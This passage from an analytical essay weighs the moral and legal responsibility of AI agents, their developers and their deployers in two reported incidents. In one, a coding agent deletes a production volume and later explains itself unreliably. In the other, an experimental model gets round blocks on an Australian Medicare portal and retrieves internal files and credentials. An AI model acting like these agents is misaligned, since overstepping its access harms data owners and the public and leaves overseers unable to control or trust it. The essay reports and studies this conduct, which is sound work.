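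The loss was therefore probably foreseeable (moderate confidence), though the agent probably did not foresee it (low confidence). Both findings depend on what the agent had read before it acted. It had good reason to expect the loss if a file it had opened labelled the volume "production", but it has a good excuse if everything it could see labelled the volume "staging".

**Value structure.** The agent evidently preferred working credentials to mismatched ones, which is enough for the three-part test. We don't know whether it gave any weight to the loss of customers' data. It called the deletion the most destructive action possible, but only afterwards. Rerunning the job with the volume clearly labelled "production" would help answer this. If the agent then left the volume alone, the fault was more likely in its foresight than in its values.

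**The people involved.** PocketOS had given the agent written rules and chosen an expensive model. Crane says he created the token only to manage web domains and would not have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab partly supports him, admitting that the process for creating tokens did not make their powers obvious. But Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds. Screenshots of the token page from April could settle this. If the page clearly offered a narrower token, PocketOS has much less of an excuse.

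The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer in this incident. Cursor could have required a person to approve destructive commands, and Crane says it advertised guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy production systems. He reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. If so, the company could foresee this kind of harm. It is less clear how much of the fault lay in Cursor's software and how much in Anthropic's model. Running the same job with another model in Cursor, and with the same model in another tool, would help to show this.

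**Accountability and liability.** Crane and Railway published their explanations within days. Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway's post appeared to admit some fault, although Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" for the deletion. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either. PocketOS contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or compensation.

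The agent can't be liable in law. The rental firms might have a claim against PocketOS, and PocketOS might have one against Cursor or Railway. In a Californian court, none of these companies could avoid liability merely by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The contracts between them may limit or shift liability, so without seeing those contracts, it is very uncertain who would finally pay.

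### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The question was part of internal training and evaluation that teaches models to find and interpret public information. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says that the models were supposed to use published statistics and that this one lacked the full set of safeguards in the company's public products.

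The agent had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for Australia's public health insurance scheme. It entered non-public parts of the site between 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

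**Causal contribution.** OpenAI has admitted that its model did this, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for the unauthorised access. A weakness in an old government system also contributed, but that does not excuse the agent.

We can be highly confident that the agent caused the breach, but less confident about how far it went. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved some, as Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports. The portal's logs would be the best check on both statements.

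**Control.** The agent could have answered that it was unable to find the figure, and it tried other methods when one failed, so it very probably controlled its behaviour in the sense of the three-part test. It is much less certain that it had guidance control, which also requires responding to moral reasons. Investigators could rerun the task on a copy of the portal with a clear notice that the files are confidential. If the agent usually stopped at the notice, that would be good evidence that it could respond to this kind of moral reason.

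**Foreseeability.** The agent's access to the non-public files was hardly unexpected. The agent probably would not have taken the steps it did unless they could get it further into the site. If so, it intended that access by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said blocks on the site were clearly telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them.

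It is therefore fairly certain that the agent foresaw the access. It is harder to establish whether it recognised that the access was unauthorised. "You do not have permission to view this file" is a prohibition, but "request failed" could mean a fault in the website. The best evidence would be the exact messages and the text the agent produced before it entered.

**Value structure.** The agent ranked an answered question above an unanswered one, so it had some value structure. It may have given the limits on access no weight, or too little. The missing safeguards don't settle this, because some safeguards block a model's actions from outside without changing what it values. If OpenAI gave full marks for a correct figure however the model obtained it, the training may have taught the model to treat a refusal as an obstacle. A judge should have little confidence about the agent's values until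 OpenAI publishes the scoring rules or somebody varies them in a rerun.

OpenAI controlled both the model's training and the decision to run it with internet access and without the full public safeguards. The company has since added network restrictions and monitoring, so stronger precautions were evidently possible, though this alone doesn't prove that leaving them out in June was careless. OpenAI has said that the model took actions the company did not intend. It discovered the breach only after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, which led it to review earlier activity.

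OpenAI could still have foreseen the general kind of harm. Almost eight weeks earlier, Crane's post about PocketOS had described an agent using access that nobody had meant it to have. A judge can be moderately confident of this finding. Records of earlier internal tests could strengthen it if they showed similar behaviour, or weaken it if extensive testing had found none.

**Accountability.** OpenAI explained what had happened and apologised, but only after a long delay. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Four weeks later it emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

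Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). On 10 November he released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, but the government did not publish the review's findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Those findings could change how a judge divides the blame for the late discovery.

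**Liability.** So far nobody seems to have faced a penalty. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. But according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI acted lawfully.

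One recommendation is a possible new offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report. Like the Italian decree, the offence would target an omission. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no new reporting duty by themselves. OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June breach, though a formal complaint to the police or unpublished legal advice could change that.

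### The findings side by side

The table gives the confidence of each finding in brackets. It leaves out Railway and Services Australia, which contributed to the harm but neither built nor deployed the agents. For the Medicare case, the developer's column covers how OpenAI trained the model, and the deployer's column covers how OpenAI ran it.

| Case and step | Agent | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
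| PocketOS: causal contribution | Sent the command (high) | Built an agent that could send it (high) | Stored the token (high) |
| PocketOS: control | Could have asked first (moderate) | Could have required approval (moderate) | Could have limited the agent's access (moderate) |
| PocketOS: foreseeability | Foreseeable (moderate), but probably not foreseen (low) | Kind of harm foreseeable (moderate) | Risk of deletion foreseeable, token's power less so (moderate) |
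| PocketOS: value structure | Had one (high), but weight given to data unknown (low) | Could weigh the harm (high) | Could weigh the harm (high) |
| PocketOS: accountability | Gave an unreliable explanation (high) | No reply in the ABC News report (high) | Published a detailed account (high) |
| PocketOS: liability | None (high) | Depends on contracts and fault (low) | Depends on contracts and fault (low) |
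| Medicare: causal contribution | Entered the portal (high) | Trained the model (high) | Ran it with internet access (high) |
| Medicare: control | Could have reported failure (high) | Could have changed the training (moderate) | Could have restricted and monitored it (high) |
| Medicare: foreseeability | Foresaw the access (moderate), but perhaps not that it was unauthorised (low) | Kind of harm foreseeable (moderate) | Kind of harm foreseeable (moderate) |
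| Medicare: value structure | Had one (high), but weight given to access limits unknown (low) | Could weigh the harm (high) | Could weigh the harm (high) |
| Medicare: accountability | No explanation published (moderate) | Explained and apologised late (high) | Explained and apologised late (high) |
| Medicare: liability | None (high) | No penalty likely (moderate) | No penalty likely (moderate) |

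On these findings, both agents probably have agentive responsibility under the three-part test. This conclusion is more secure for the Medicare agent because it doesn't depend on what the agent should have checked.

### Where careful judges could differ

Two judges could agree on every fact about PocketOS and still disagree about whether the loss was foreseeable. One might compare the agent with a competent programmer, who would have checked what was on a volume before deleting it. The other might consider only what this agent could have worked out, and wait for reruns of the agent before blaming it. A judge who used the logicians' narrower definition of agentive responsibility would also ask whether the agent thought the volume might hold live data. If it was certain that the volume held only test data, it would not be agentively responsible under that definition, however careless it was.

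In the Medicare case, judges are more likely to disagree about values. The agent's preference for an answer satisfies the three-part test, but List and Pettit would also require the agent to be able to judge whether getting the answer that way was permissible. Nothing published so far shows that it had this ability. A judge who follows them could hold OpenAI fully answerable for the breach without holding the agent responsible.

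Judges may also disagree about the companies. A judge who expects a small firm to rely on its suppliers will be lenient with PocketOS and stricter with Railway and Cursor. Another may think anyone who lets an agent run commands should first find out which access tokens it can reach. For OpenAI, they would disagree mainly about how much the company should have expected in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A judge who thinks a tendency to overstep was already well known will regard running the model without full safeguards as careless. One who thinks breaking into a government website was a new kind of behaviour may excuse the decision to run the model, but would still have to explain why OpenAI took four weeks to send an email.
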